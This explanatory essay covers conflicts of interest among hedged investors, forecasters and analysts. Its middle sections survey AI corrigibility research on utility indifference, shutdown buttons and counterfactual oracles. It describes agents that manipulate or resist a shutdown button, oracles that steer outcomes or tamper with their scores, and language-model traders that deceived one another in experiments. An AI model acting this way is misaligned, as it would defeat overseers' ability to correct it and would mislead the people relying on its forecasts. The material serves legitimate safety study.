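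It is unclear how much Aurelius stood to gain from a default. A news report posted by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, the industry panels that decide when swaps pay out, said only that Aurelius would "possibly" profit from the swaps. Like any noteholder, Aurelius also stood to gain from winning the case if it had bought notes at a discount. The ruling itself didn't trigger a payout. Jones Day's *Windstream* (2019) reports that the committee found no failure to pay, apparently because it felt bound by its own 2017 decision. The bankruptcy filing was different because swaps normally cover bankruptcy.

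Even if Aurelius sought the default mainly to profit from its swaps, the court agreed that Windstream had broken the terms of the notes. Thomas, who had good reason to want Windstream to win, had wrongly predicted in September 2018, "Obviously, we are going to win."

### From votes to advice

Perry's votes would have counted even if every other shareholder had known why it was casting them. Aurelius had a legal right to enforce the notes, and its case depended on what Windstream had agreed to. An advisor, by contrast, can influence a client only if the client trusts its forecast, and a client who finds out about the advisor's positions can ignore the forecast or ask somebody else.

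But advice can be a much cheaper way to influence a vote. Perry spent $5.76 million on its votes. An advisor whose clients owned a tenth of Mylan might have won as many votes by telling them that the merger would raise the share price. An accuracy fee of $1,000 would do little to deter an advisor who stood to make millions from the merger.

An advisor's positions can also combine in the same misleading way. Perry could have truthfully told Mylan's other shareholders that it had hedged every Mylan share it owned, but its preference came from its shares in King. A fully insured lender could also truthfully say that it had nothing to lose from a default. A client needs to know what the advisor would receive, across all its holdings, if the merger closes, fails or is renegotiated. A client who asked only about the merger closing or failing would also miss an advisor whose options lose money when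 the share price barely moves.

The benefit of a tougher lender may also carry over to forecasters. An advisor that owns 1,000 of the target's shares loses $4,000 if its pessimistic forecast lowers the price by $4, so it may hesitate to publish. If it has also shorted 1,000 shares, it can publish the bad news without losing money. If it has shorted 1,500, it makes $2,000 from the same forecast and, like the over-insured lender, has a reason to want a bad outcome.

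## Can an agent be designed to be indifferent to what it predicts?

Perry and the over-insured lenders chose their own hedges and ended up preferring one outcome. A developer can instead choose the hedge for an AI by changing its goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not an event happens.

### Cancelling the difference

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined an AI that people want to be able to destroy if it turns against them. Giving someone a detonator may not help much, because a capable AI can take control of it first. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding in its plan, it would have no reason to take control of the detonator.

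Nobody knows how much the AI values getting away with it, so the developer can't set the two values equal by hand. Armstrong's rule gets around this. The developer picks an event X, such as the one that sets off the explosives, and changes the AI's values only in cases where X occurs:

new value = old value − value it expected if X occurred + value it expected if X did not occur.

Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if X occurs and 4 if it doesn't. If the probability of X is p, the agent expects 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p, so raising p by 0.1 is worth 0.6 to it. The rule subtracts 6 from the value of every outcome in which X occurs. The agent then expects 4 whether or not X occurs, so it gains nothing by changing p. It still prefers some outcomes of X to others. If the 10 was the average of a good result worth 13 and a bad one worth 7, these become 7 and 1, and the good result is still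 worth 6 more.

The compensation has the same form as a hedge, though Armstrong doesn't make the comparison. An agent that would get 10 if X occurs and 4 otherwise could sell six contracts that each pay 1 if X occurs, so it would owe 6 only in that case. If buyers in a market paid 0.5 per contract, the agent would end up with 7 in either outcome. The developer pays nothing, so the agent ends up with 4 in either outcome, and it can't refuse the arrangement.

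Whether a hedge makes an agent indifferent depends on its size. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and then it has to make electric cars. The agent can give up some production to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. When an electric car made after the press earned 1.5 or less, the agent lobbied for a delay. When it earned 2.5 or more, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. At exactly 2, the agent didn't lobby.

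A developer who fixed the compensation in advance would have to get the amount right, and it could soon be out of date. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015), an agent that starts out indifferent to being shut down and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown. Armstrong's rule therefore uses the values the agent expects just before X happens or fails to happen, given everything it has done up to then. This makes the compensation adjust to the agent's behaviour, which is the source of most objections to utility indifference.

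### Why the agent's bets stop revealing its beliefs

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that X will occur, and somebody offers it a bet that wins 1 if X fails and loses 99 if X occurs. On average, anyone with the agent's beliefs would expect to lose 89. A trader who had hedged by selling six contracts would refuse, because the contracts don't cover the new loss. The agent with Armstrong's compensation accepts:

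| | X occurs | X fails |
|---|---|---|
| No bet, original values | 10 | 4 |
| No bet, after compensation | 4 | 4 |
| Bet, original values | −89 | 5 |
| Bet, after compensation | 5 | 5 |

If the agent takes the bet, the rule adds 94 to its value when X occurs, which makes up for the loss and also credits it with the win, so only the payoff when X fails still counts. But the compensation exists only in the agent's goals, and whoever owns its bank account still loses the 99.

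Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proved in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that if an agent's reward is constant whenever some event occurs, and the agent can't affect the event's probability, then it behaves exactly like an agent that thinks the event is impossible. They call this "effective disbelief". For example, if a coin landing heads gives an agent the same reward whatever it does, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, even if it isn't at all certain of tails.

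Anyone inferring the agent's belief from its bets would conclude that it gives X a probability of zero. A scoring rule doesn't elicit the belief either. If the agent values its forecasting fee, the compensation covers the fee too, and only the payment when X fails affects its report. Under the quadratic rule, a report of q earns 1 − q² when X fails, so the agent reports 0. This report contains no information, whereas a hedged forecaster that reports the market price at least passes on what other traders think.

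The distortion also affects answers to related questions. Suppose X is the merger closing, and the client also pays the agent to forecast the value of the target's shares. The agent believes the merger has a 0.9 probability of closing, and that the shares will be worth $50 if it closes and $30 if it fails, so their expected value is $48. The agent answers $30, because it cares only about its score if the merger fails.

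The agent still holds the belief, though. Armstrong's rule changes its values but not its probabilities, which it needs to work out the compensation. The 10 and the 4 are averages over the possible outcomes with X and without it, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The 0.9 cancels out of these averages, but they come from the same model of the world. If the agent really became certain that X couldn't fail, the calculation could break down. Armstrong warns that it would then be averaging over worlds with a total probability of zero, which means dividing zero by zero.

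A developer might therefore recover the 0.9 by inspecting the agent's model of the world, if the agent stores its probabilities in a form that people can read, or get the forecast from a separate system whose goals include no compensation for X. The developer can't elicit the forecast by offering the agent a reward that the compensation covers.

### Failing to prepare, and managing the news

Soares and colleagues studied a version of the rule for an agent that should do its normal work until people press a shutdown button, and then shut down safely. They proved that the agent shuts down when people press the button, but that until then it acts exactly as if nobody will ever press it.

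It therefore won't use any resources to prepare for X. For example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery stop safely after a shutdown. This is the 99-to-1 bet in another form, since the agent ignores any benefit it would receive only if X occurs. An advisor with the same indifference to a merger would not plan for what to do if the merger closed.

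The agent also has a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean that the coin had landed heads, so the agent would expect 10, and it therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

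So this agent doesn't care how likely X is, but it does care which circumstances X happens in. An advisor with this kind of indifference to the merger might help it close whenever another of the advisor's projects had gone badly.

Armstrong's original proposal avoids the trick with the coin by using a random event that the agent can't influence, preferably a quantum measurement. In the shutdown case, the measurement might decide whether the button's signal gets through. But as *Forum Digest: Corrigibility, Utility Indifference, and Related Control Ideas* (2015) explains, the agent still acts on the wrong probabilities, so it still does stupid things. Clients also usually want forecasts of votes and prices, which a forecaster may well be able to influence, rather than forecasts of quantum measurements.

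Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the compensation also has to be calculated from the agent's own estimates. If the developer thinks X is worth 10 to the agent and subtracts 6, but the agent expects 12, it still has a stake of 2 in X. Having the agent do the calculation solves this, but Armstrong calls it potentially dangerous to leave this to an AI that is also rewriting itself. The agent may also have no reason to keep the compensation. In a related scheme for switching an agent from one goal to another, Armstrong and O'Rourke found that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction.

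Holtman's factory agent calculates its own compensation when the public presses the button. Holtman proved that agents of this type meet all five requirements set out by Soares and colleagues, including that any machines the agents build must also obey the button. The proof assumes a universe with nothing hostile enough to break the agent's safety features. Holtman later described a case in which an agent meets every requirement but is still harder to correct than people would like.

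### Imagining that someone else decides

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares Armstrong's method with causal indifference, which Taylor proposed later, in 2016. The agent imagines two cases, one in which something outside its control makes X happen and one in which something outside its control prevents X, and looks for the plan that does best across both. It has no reason to influence X, because X doesn't depend on its actions in either case, but it still prepares for X because both cases count. Carey and Everitt's main criticism is that the agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

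Causal indifference creates a further problem for a forecaster because the developer has to decide how much weight each case gets. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that gives X a weight of w does best by reporting w, so the client receives the weight the developer chose instead of a forecast based on what the agent has learned. If the two cases count equally, the agent always reports 0.5. Armstrong's method amounts to giving X a weight of zero.

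An agent that imagines X comes from outside also treats X as independent of its actual causes. Suppose the merger can close only if shareholders approve it and always closes if they do, and the agent is 90% sure that they will. If it gives closing and failing equal weight, it acts as if there were a 5% chance that the merger will close after shareholders reject it, and a 45% chance that it will fail after they approve it. Both are impossible, and anyone who understands the agent's design could sell it bets on them. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which uses such a design, concedes that bets with outsiders might also give the agent a reason to manipulate the button.

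Other methods may have these problems too. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet innocuous-looking conditions will often try to press the shutdown button or prevent it from being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved problem. Some recent work uses other approaches instead of indifference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, ranks the agent's goals so that keeping its off switch working comes first, and the agent pursues its task only within that limit.

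### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Effective disbelief is a nuisance when the client wants a forecast of X. It becomes useful if X is the event that somebody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use it to design a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions, and this one works as follows:

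1. The client asks a question that an automatic system will be able to check later, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is an erasure, the automatic system waits for the result and pays the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
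5. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.

When people read the oracle's answer, its reward is the same whatever it says, so it acts as if nobody will ever read it. Its best answer is the probability the event would have if nobody saw the forecast. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that the random choice makes the oracle unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

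When shareholders liked to vote with the expected winner, an ordinary advisor did best by publishing 0.8 instead of 0.7. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.7, because it earns a reward only when no shareholder has seen its forecast.

The oracle isn't indifferent to the merger, though. After it reports 0.7 and its answer is erased, it still gets a higher score if the merger closes than if it fails. The protocol only stops it from acting on that preference through its answer. If it could also send emails, it could lobby shareholders. The automatic system has to be secure too, since an oracle that could tamper with its own score wouldn't need to be accurate.

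### What the client gives up

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if people did. The network learned to forecast the fixed amounts almost perfectly, but its forecasts were wrong whenever people read them. For example, it forecast 6 for a company whose fixed amount was 6, and the company earned 7.8 when people read that forecast, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

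Whether this is a fault depends on what the client wants to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants people to act on the predictions and keep them from coming true. The right forecast for that person describes what will happen if nobody hears the warning. Such a forecast is much less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after everyone has read the forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects more generally that people consult an oracle so that its answers will influence them.

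*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests getting a second forecast that doesn't assume an erasure and comparing the two. For the company above, the forecasts would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap measures how much the answer could change the result. But to get the second forecast, the client has to use a predictor that looks for self-fulfilling answers, which the counterfactual oracle was meant to avoid.

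The protocol also makes training slow. If it erases 1% of answers, the client has to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored ones, and never sees the answers to those 1,000. Rubi and Johannes, in an online post about oracles, describe the process as expensive and time-consuming. Erasing a larger share of answers would speed up training but leave more questions unanswered. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. This avoids losing real answers, but the forecasts then depend on how well the oracle's designers specified that world.

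Some questions are also unsuitable, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody will test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. A client who would run the trial only after an encouraging forecast therefore can't use the oracle to decide whether to run it.

The client also has to resist putting the same question to a second oracle when an erasure hides the answer, even if the question is important. The first oracle can anticipate a second attempt, and will then forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask again in practice, perhaps in different words.

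The same thing can happen if two companies each run a counterfactual oracle. Suppose both oracles forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. Each forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but investors read the other's. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first should forecast 7.8. If the first forecasts 7.8, the second should forecast 8.88, and so on until both forecast 10.5. Both oracles have followed the protocol and together produced the self-fulfilling forecast. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this would require oracles that forecast a world in which no oracles can exist, and they know of no way to train such an oracle.

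### Ignoring all consequences, or only the distant ones

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it takes no account of what its forecast might change. A myopic oracle cares only about its score on the current question, but it may still consider how its answer will affect that score. In the example of the shareholders who follow the expected winner, they would behave differently:

| Type of oracle | Effects it considers | Forecast for the merger |
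|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | None | 0.70 |
| Myopic but aware of consequences | Effects on this merger | 0.80 |
| Neither | Effects on this merger and on later questions | Depends on what it expects clients to ask next |

Myopia still removes several reasons for an oracle to interfere. An oracle that maximises its total score over its lifetime would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, and might give a bad answer today to get them. One that minimises its total error would do better if people stopped asking questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the whole world more predictable. However, a myopic oracle might still cause a bank run if announcing one improved its score on that question.

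A counterfactual oracle has to be made myopic, with a reward that depends only on the current question. If it cares about its scores on future questions, it can use the answers that people do read to influence what they ask next.

Developers can't easily tell which type of oracle they have trained. Most training uses questions whose outcomes are already known, such as whether past mergers closed. No forecast can change those outcomes, so all three types in the table would give the same answers. They would differ only once people started acting on their forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce myopia by default, but is unlikely to produce complete blindness to consequences without some method that nobody has found yet.

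*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) is more optimistic. The paper aims for a predictor with no stake in the outcomes it forecasts. It proposes training only on a fixed set of data, so that nothing the predictor brings about after release can affect its training or the choice of its successors. Unlike the hedged shareholder, the predictor would still be trained to be accurate, but only on questions it had no power to influence, so training would never reward it for steering events. It is less clear that the predictor would go on ignoring its influence once it had some, since the training data contain no examples of that situation.

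Language models already learn in roughly this way. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, their training is consequence-blind because a model's predictions can't change the text it is learning to predict. This stops being true when the text includes the output of AI models. For example, a model's forecast might help a merger close, and the next version of the model might then be trained on news reports of the closing.

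## Do today's AI forecasters hold positions in what they predict?

AI forecasters are now good enough that people pay for their predictions and bet on them, and some companies do both with the same forecasts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. One of these systems, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the institute extrapolates from those answers.

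Live contests on Metaculus show similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. That gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and it was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. An AI from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026), who notes a working relationship with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by late August AIs held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. AI is weaker at conditional forecasts, such as whether a merger will close if the board offers cash. Experts who spoke to the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought top superforecasters were still better at these.

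### Companies that bet on the forecasts they sell

FutureSearch sells forecasts made by AI agents and also trades on them, betting where they differ most from market prices. On 9 June 2026, it began trading with $100,000 of real money on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on real-world events. By 11 August the account held $105,910, though none of its 70 bets had settled. Its Kalshi trades are public, and its website lists its bets, most with its forecast and the market price alongside (FutureSearch, 2026).

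Its simulated portfolios have longer but mixed records. One on Kalshi gained 49.8% between February and August, and one on Polymarket lost 19.6% between April and August.

The most profitable of the simulated bets shows why a client can't work out a forecaster's stake from its forecast. FutureSearch gave Chong Won-oh an 87% chance of winning the election for mayor of Seoul, while the market price implied 90%. A contract that paid $1 if Chong lost therefore cost 10 cents, but by FutureSearch's forecast it was worth 13. The simulation bet against Chong, though anyone who saw only the 87% would have guessed that FutureSearch was betting on him. It bought 29,566 contracts for about $2,957, and they paid $29,566 when he lost.

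A position can also outlast the forecast behind it. In August, FutureSearch's latest forecast gave Miguel Díaz-Canel, the president of Cuba, a 29% chance of leaving office in 2026, while the market price was 16%. By that forecast, contracts that paid if he left were underpriced, but one of FutureSearch's portfolios held 7,963 contracts that paid if he stayed. It had bought them at an average of 43 cents, and they were trading at 84. The forecast was almost three weeks old, so FutureSearch may not have updated it.

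Betting on many events isn't a hedge either. In August, FutureSearch's open bets included contracts that would pay if Iran didn't surrender its enriched uranium, if the US and Iran didn't reach a new nuclear deal, and if shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stayed low. These bets would tend to win or lose together. Unless other holdings offset them, a portfolio like this gains from a continued standoff, which a client asking about oil prices might want to know.

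A company that trades on its forecasts also gains when other traders believe them. If the market had moved from 90% to 87% after FutureSearch published its forecast for Seoul, the 10-cent contracts would have risen to 13 cents, and FutureSearch could have sold them for a 30% profit before anyone voted. A company trading with $100,000 has little to gain this way, but a large fund that published its forecasts could make a lot of money by persuading other traders, whether or not the forecasts were right.

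### What a market-neutral portfolio is hedged against

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting company who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, meaning one hedged against the market as a whole. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares that look cheap and shorts $100 of shares that look expensive. If every share falls by 10%, the investor loses $10 on the first group and gains $10 on the second. If the cheap shares do 5% better than the expensive ones, the investor makes about $5 whether the market rises or falls.

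An advisor with this portfolio has little reason to distort a forecast of a stock market crash. But it has a stake in any forecast about the companies it has bought or shorted, since the hedge leaves those bets in place.

The portfolio was probably FutureSearch's, because Alexander later calls FutureSearch the company that claims to be beating the stock market. In August 2025, FutureSearch forecast the revenues, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500. It then simulated buying 51 companies that looked undervalued and shorting 231 that looked overvalued, with equal amounts of money on each side. Because the portfolio is only simulated, nobody has a financial stake in it.

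The portfolio also wasn't fully market-neutral, even with equal amounts on each side. When the market moved by 10%, the portfolio tended to move by about 5% in the same direction. By 10 August 2026 it had returned 27.5% before trading costs, compared with 23.5% for the S&P 500. FutureSearch estimates that 10.9% a year was left after allowing for the portfolio's exposure to the market. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* had put that figure at 21% as of May. Because the estimate roughly halved in three months, the record is weak evidence of skill.

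Another founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander identifies the company as Preseen, which also sells forecasts. Some of its forecasts reach people who aren't customers through Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents predictions from Preseen, FutureSearch and a third company, Mantic, with the reasoning behind them. It is unclear whether Preseen bets on the questions it answers for other people.

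### Agents that trade for their customers

In September 2026, the investing app Public announced that its customers could use AI agents to trade Kalshi's contracts. A customer describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the customer approves them before trading starts. The agent can't trade outside those rules (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Robinhood, one of the largest American trading platforms for individuals, had announced in May that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*).

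With Public's agents, the customer holds the position and decides whether it is a hedge. Someone who owns shares in a drug company could tell the agent to buy contracts that pay if regulators reject the company's new drug. The same instruction from someone without the shares would be an ordinary bet. The agent follows the market price and doesn't need to make a forecast that a stake could distort. That would change if the same AI also advised customers on which bets to make.

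| | Who holds the position | Who sees the forecast | Is it hedged? | What is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch on Kalshi | FutureSearch | Customers and the public | Apparently not | Trades and most of the forecasts behind them |
| FutureSearch's share portfolio | Nobody, as it is simulated | The public | Partly, against the market | Forecasts, choice of companies and returns |
| Preseen on Kalshi | Preseen or its founder | Customers and the public | Unclear | The founder's account of the gains |
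| Public's agents | The customer | The agent needs no forecast | Up to the customer | Trading rules, which the customer approves |

### Rewarding accuracy or rewarding profit

A developer can train a forecaster by scoring its accuracy or by rewarding it for the money its forecasts would have made. The main difference is that profit depends on the information already reflected in market prices.

Under a market scoring rule, a forecaster's profit is its own score minus the score of the previous market price. Suppose a merger really has a 0.7 chance of closing, and both scores follow the quadratic rule:

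| Market price | Report | Expected score | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 |

A forecaster that copies the market price can score well, but it never makes a profit. ForecastBench makes this copying possible by giving forecasters the market price on questions from prediction platforms. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared the entries with those prices in August 2026. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they were given. None scored better by a statistically significant margin after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

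So an AI can match the best human forecasters on this benchmark without being able to make money from its forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but that result also concerns accuracy rather than profit.

But profit doesn't always reward honest probabilities. Suppose a developer has the AI buy one contract whenever its forecast is above the market price. If the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.7, the AI makes 20 cents on average whether it forecasts 0.51 or 0.99. Training on these profits would teach it whether to forecast above or below the price, but not what probability to report.

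The developer can fix this by making the size of the bet depend on the forecast. If an AI that reports q always bets whatever would make its money grow fastest if q were correct, its money is multiplied by

- q/π if the event occurs, and
- (1 − q)/(1 − π) if it does not,

where π is the market price. In the example, a report of 0.7 multiplies the AI's money by 1.4 if the merger closes and by 0.6 if it fails, which works out at growth of about 9% per bet over the long run. If the AI reported 0.99 every time, it would lose about half its money per bet. The logarithm of the growth is the AI's logarithmic score minus the market price's, and the AI can't change the market price's score. Rewarding growth therefore gives the same incentive to report honestly as rewarding the logarithmic score.

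This works only if the AI bases its bet on the same number it gives the client. If it trades on one number and reports another to the client, trading profit gives it no reason to report honestly.

Profit gives a forecaster a stronger reason to look for information that other traders lack, an incentive that disappears when everyone copies the price. Galanis cites a study of real prediction markets by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in which informed traders were a small minority. Only they earned the profits expected of informed traders, and forecasts were more accurate in markets that included them.

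But some ways of making money don't improve prices. In simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025), AI traders that learned by trial and error colluded and made the market less efficient. A forecaster trained on live profits could also gain by withholding information from its client until it had finished trading, or by influencing the event it was predicting. Training only on past events removes the incentive to influence them.

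A trading record also takes a long time to become informative. FutureSearch's bet on Seoul had an expected profit of 3 cents on a 10-cent contract, if its forecast was right. With that edge, it would take about 500 unrelated bets for the average profit to reach twice its standard error. Choosing the questions where the forecaster disagrees most with the market makes this harder, because a large disagreement often means the forecaster has made a mistake.

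### Language models as traders

Galanis tested whether AI traders could combine their private information by trading. Each market had three traders and a contract that paid 1 if a company's profits passed a target. This depended on the answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Each trader knew some of the answers, and together they knew enough to be certain of the result. Each started with £1,000, and they took turns trading under a market scoring rule that rewarded them for moving the price to match their own beliefs.

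In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models had four versions of the problem:

| Version | The contract pays if | True answers | What each trader knows | Median final probability of the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two answers are yes | Yes, yes, yes | One answer | Almost 1 |
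| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | One answer | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | One answer | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | Two answers | 0.50 |

In the very hard version, the traders have to draw conclusions from a price that doesn't move. There are three questions, A, B and C. The first trader knows that B and C are both yes. The contract then pays only if A is no, which has a 50% chance, so the trader sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that B and C aren't both no, because the first trader would then have known the contract was worthless. The second trader knows that A and C are yes but doesn't know B, so it leaves the price at 0.5.

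The third trader knows that A and B are yes and can now work out C. If C were no, the second trader would have worked out that B was yes, known that exactly two answers were yes, and raised the price to 1. It didn't, so C must be yes, and the third trader should cut the price to 0. In the median market, the traders didn't reach this conclusion, and the final price was no better than a coin toss.

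The medians also leave out some very bad results. In some markets, the traders pushed the price almost all the way to the wrong answer, which made the average error large in all four versions. More capable teams did better mostly by avoiding these failures, not by being more accurate in the typical market. More capable traders earned more, but a trader earned less when its team was more capable. So profit also differs from a score in that it depends on how good the other forecasters are.

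In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right answer more often than the earlier models in the three easier versions. They did about as badly in the hardest one, but their prices tended to finish near 0.5, whereas the earlier models had been confidently wrong. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

Galanis also started the markets at different prices (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) to see whether a misleading price would last. On average the starting price made no difference, though it did in the very hard version. This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment on Manifold, where more than half of an artificial price change remained after two months. But Galanis's traders knew that their combined information determined the answer, which is rarely true of a real event.

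Experiments on price bubbles have had mixed results. Galanis reports that Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language models kept the price of an asset close to its true value in a setting where people reliably create bubbles. Saxena and colleagues (2026) found outcomes ranging from accurate prices to bubbles, and found that advanced models exploited weaker ones.

### What the traders told one another

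In some of Galanis's markets, traders could post public comments, and each also wrote private explanations of its trades that only it could see on later turns. In 99% of markets, the public comments were on average much shorter than the private explanations and had little in common with them. When Galanis told the traders how earlier markets had turned out, they shared less of what they knew and were more likely to deceive the others about it.

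This could be strategic, since a trader can profit from information for longer if nobody else has it. But telling the traders to maximise their profit over the whole market, not just the current round, made no difference. They also revealed more in rounds three, six and nine, even in nine-round markets, where they could still make money after rounds three and six. And they didn't reveal more on their own last turn, when honesty wouldn't have reduced their profit. Galanis concludes that they were imitating patterns and couldn't plan ahead.

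The traders' comments were addressed to rivals, so they are weak evidence of what a model's output for a paying client would be. The traders had also chosen their own positions. An experimenter would have to give different positions to models with the same information to find out whether a position changes a model's output.

### Testing a model with a stake

None of these experiments told a model that it, its user or its maker had a stake in an event and then asked it for a probability or a recommendation. Galanis's traders had a directional stake once they had bought contracts, because they gained from one particular outcome. No experiment gave a model a hedged stake, so they give no direct evidence of how a hedged AI would behave.

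Such a test would be easy to run. The experimenter could give a model the same documents about many mergers and change only what it says about the holdings of the model's maker:

| The maker's holdings | What might change |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing (this is the comparison group) |
| 1,000 of the target's shares | The average forecast |
| 1,000 shares owned and 1,000 shorted | The amount of research and the accuracy |
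| Calls and puts on the shares | The size and timing of revisions |

If its maker held unhedged shares, the model might raise its forecasts to help its maker or lower them to look impartial, and either would change the average forecast. The average alone would not reveal whether a model did less research because its maker was hedged, or made needless revisions because its maker owned options.

The model might guess that it was being tested and behave better than usual. A clean result would also be weak evidence of a company's honesty if its forecasting model doesn't know what the company owns. The model's forecasts may be honest, but the people who run it still choose which ones to publish and when. To detect bias in those choices, a client would need to compare the dates of the company's forecasts with the dates of its trades, which is possible for FutureSearch's Kalshi account because the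 account's trades are public.

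## What do conflict-of-interest rules ask of analysts, and would they catch a hedged advisor?

Stock analysts have to tell readers about their investments. Regulators wrote the rules mainly for analysts who own the shares they recommend or whose employers want business from the companies they cover, and a hedged analyst may fit neither description.

To test the rules, suppose three analysts publish reports on the target company in the merger story. The shareholder owns 1,000 of its shares. The hedged analyst also owns 1,000 but has shorted 1,000, so he neither gains nor loses when the price changes. The straddle owner holds both calls and puts on 1,000 shares and gains if the price moves far enough in either direction.

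### What American analysts have to disclose

The main American rule is FINRA Rule 2241, *Research Analysts and Research Reports*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates US brokerages under the SEC's supervision. A research report must disclose whether the analyst, or anyone in the analyst's household, has a financial interest in the company's shares or debt. It must also describe "the nature of such interest", including whether it includes "any option, right, warrant, future, long or short position".

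The rule explicitly covers derivatives, has no minimum size, and doesn't let analysts subtract one position from another. The shareholder must disclose the shares, the hedged analyst must disclose both the shares and the short position, and the straddle owner must disclose the calls and puts. A reader who knows how options work could guess from this that the straddle owner gains from large price swings.

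Readers could only guess at an analyst's incentives from the disclosure, because the rule doesn't mention amounts. An analyst who owned 1,000 shares and had shorted 1,500 could give the same description as the hedged analyst, but would profit if the merger failed. Someone with calls on 1,000 shares and puts on 50 could give the same description as the straddle owner, but has mostly bet on a rise.

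The rule requires less disclosure about the analyst's employer. A brokerage must disclose when it owns 1% or more of the company's shares, with ownership defined as it is in the reports that large shareholders file with the SEC. That definition doesn't subtract short positions, so a brokerage that owned 2% of the company and had hedged every share would make the same disclosure as an unhedged one. A brokerage that had only shorted the shares would have nothing to disclose under this provision.

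A brokerage must also disclose whether it makes a market in the shares and "any other material conflict of interest". A large options position could count as such a conflict, but the brokerage must disclose it only if the analyst, or someone else who can influence the report, knows about it or has reason to. The rule also requires brokerages to insulate analysts from trading staff who might bias them. If that works, an analyst may not know that the trading desk owns a million straddles. Readers won't find out either, but the analyst will have no reason to write a report that helps the desk.

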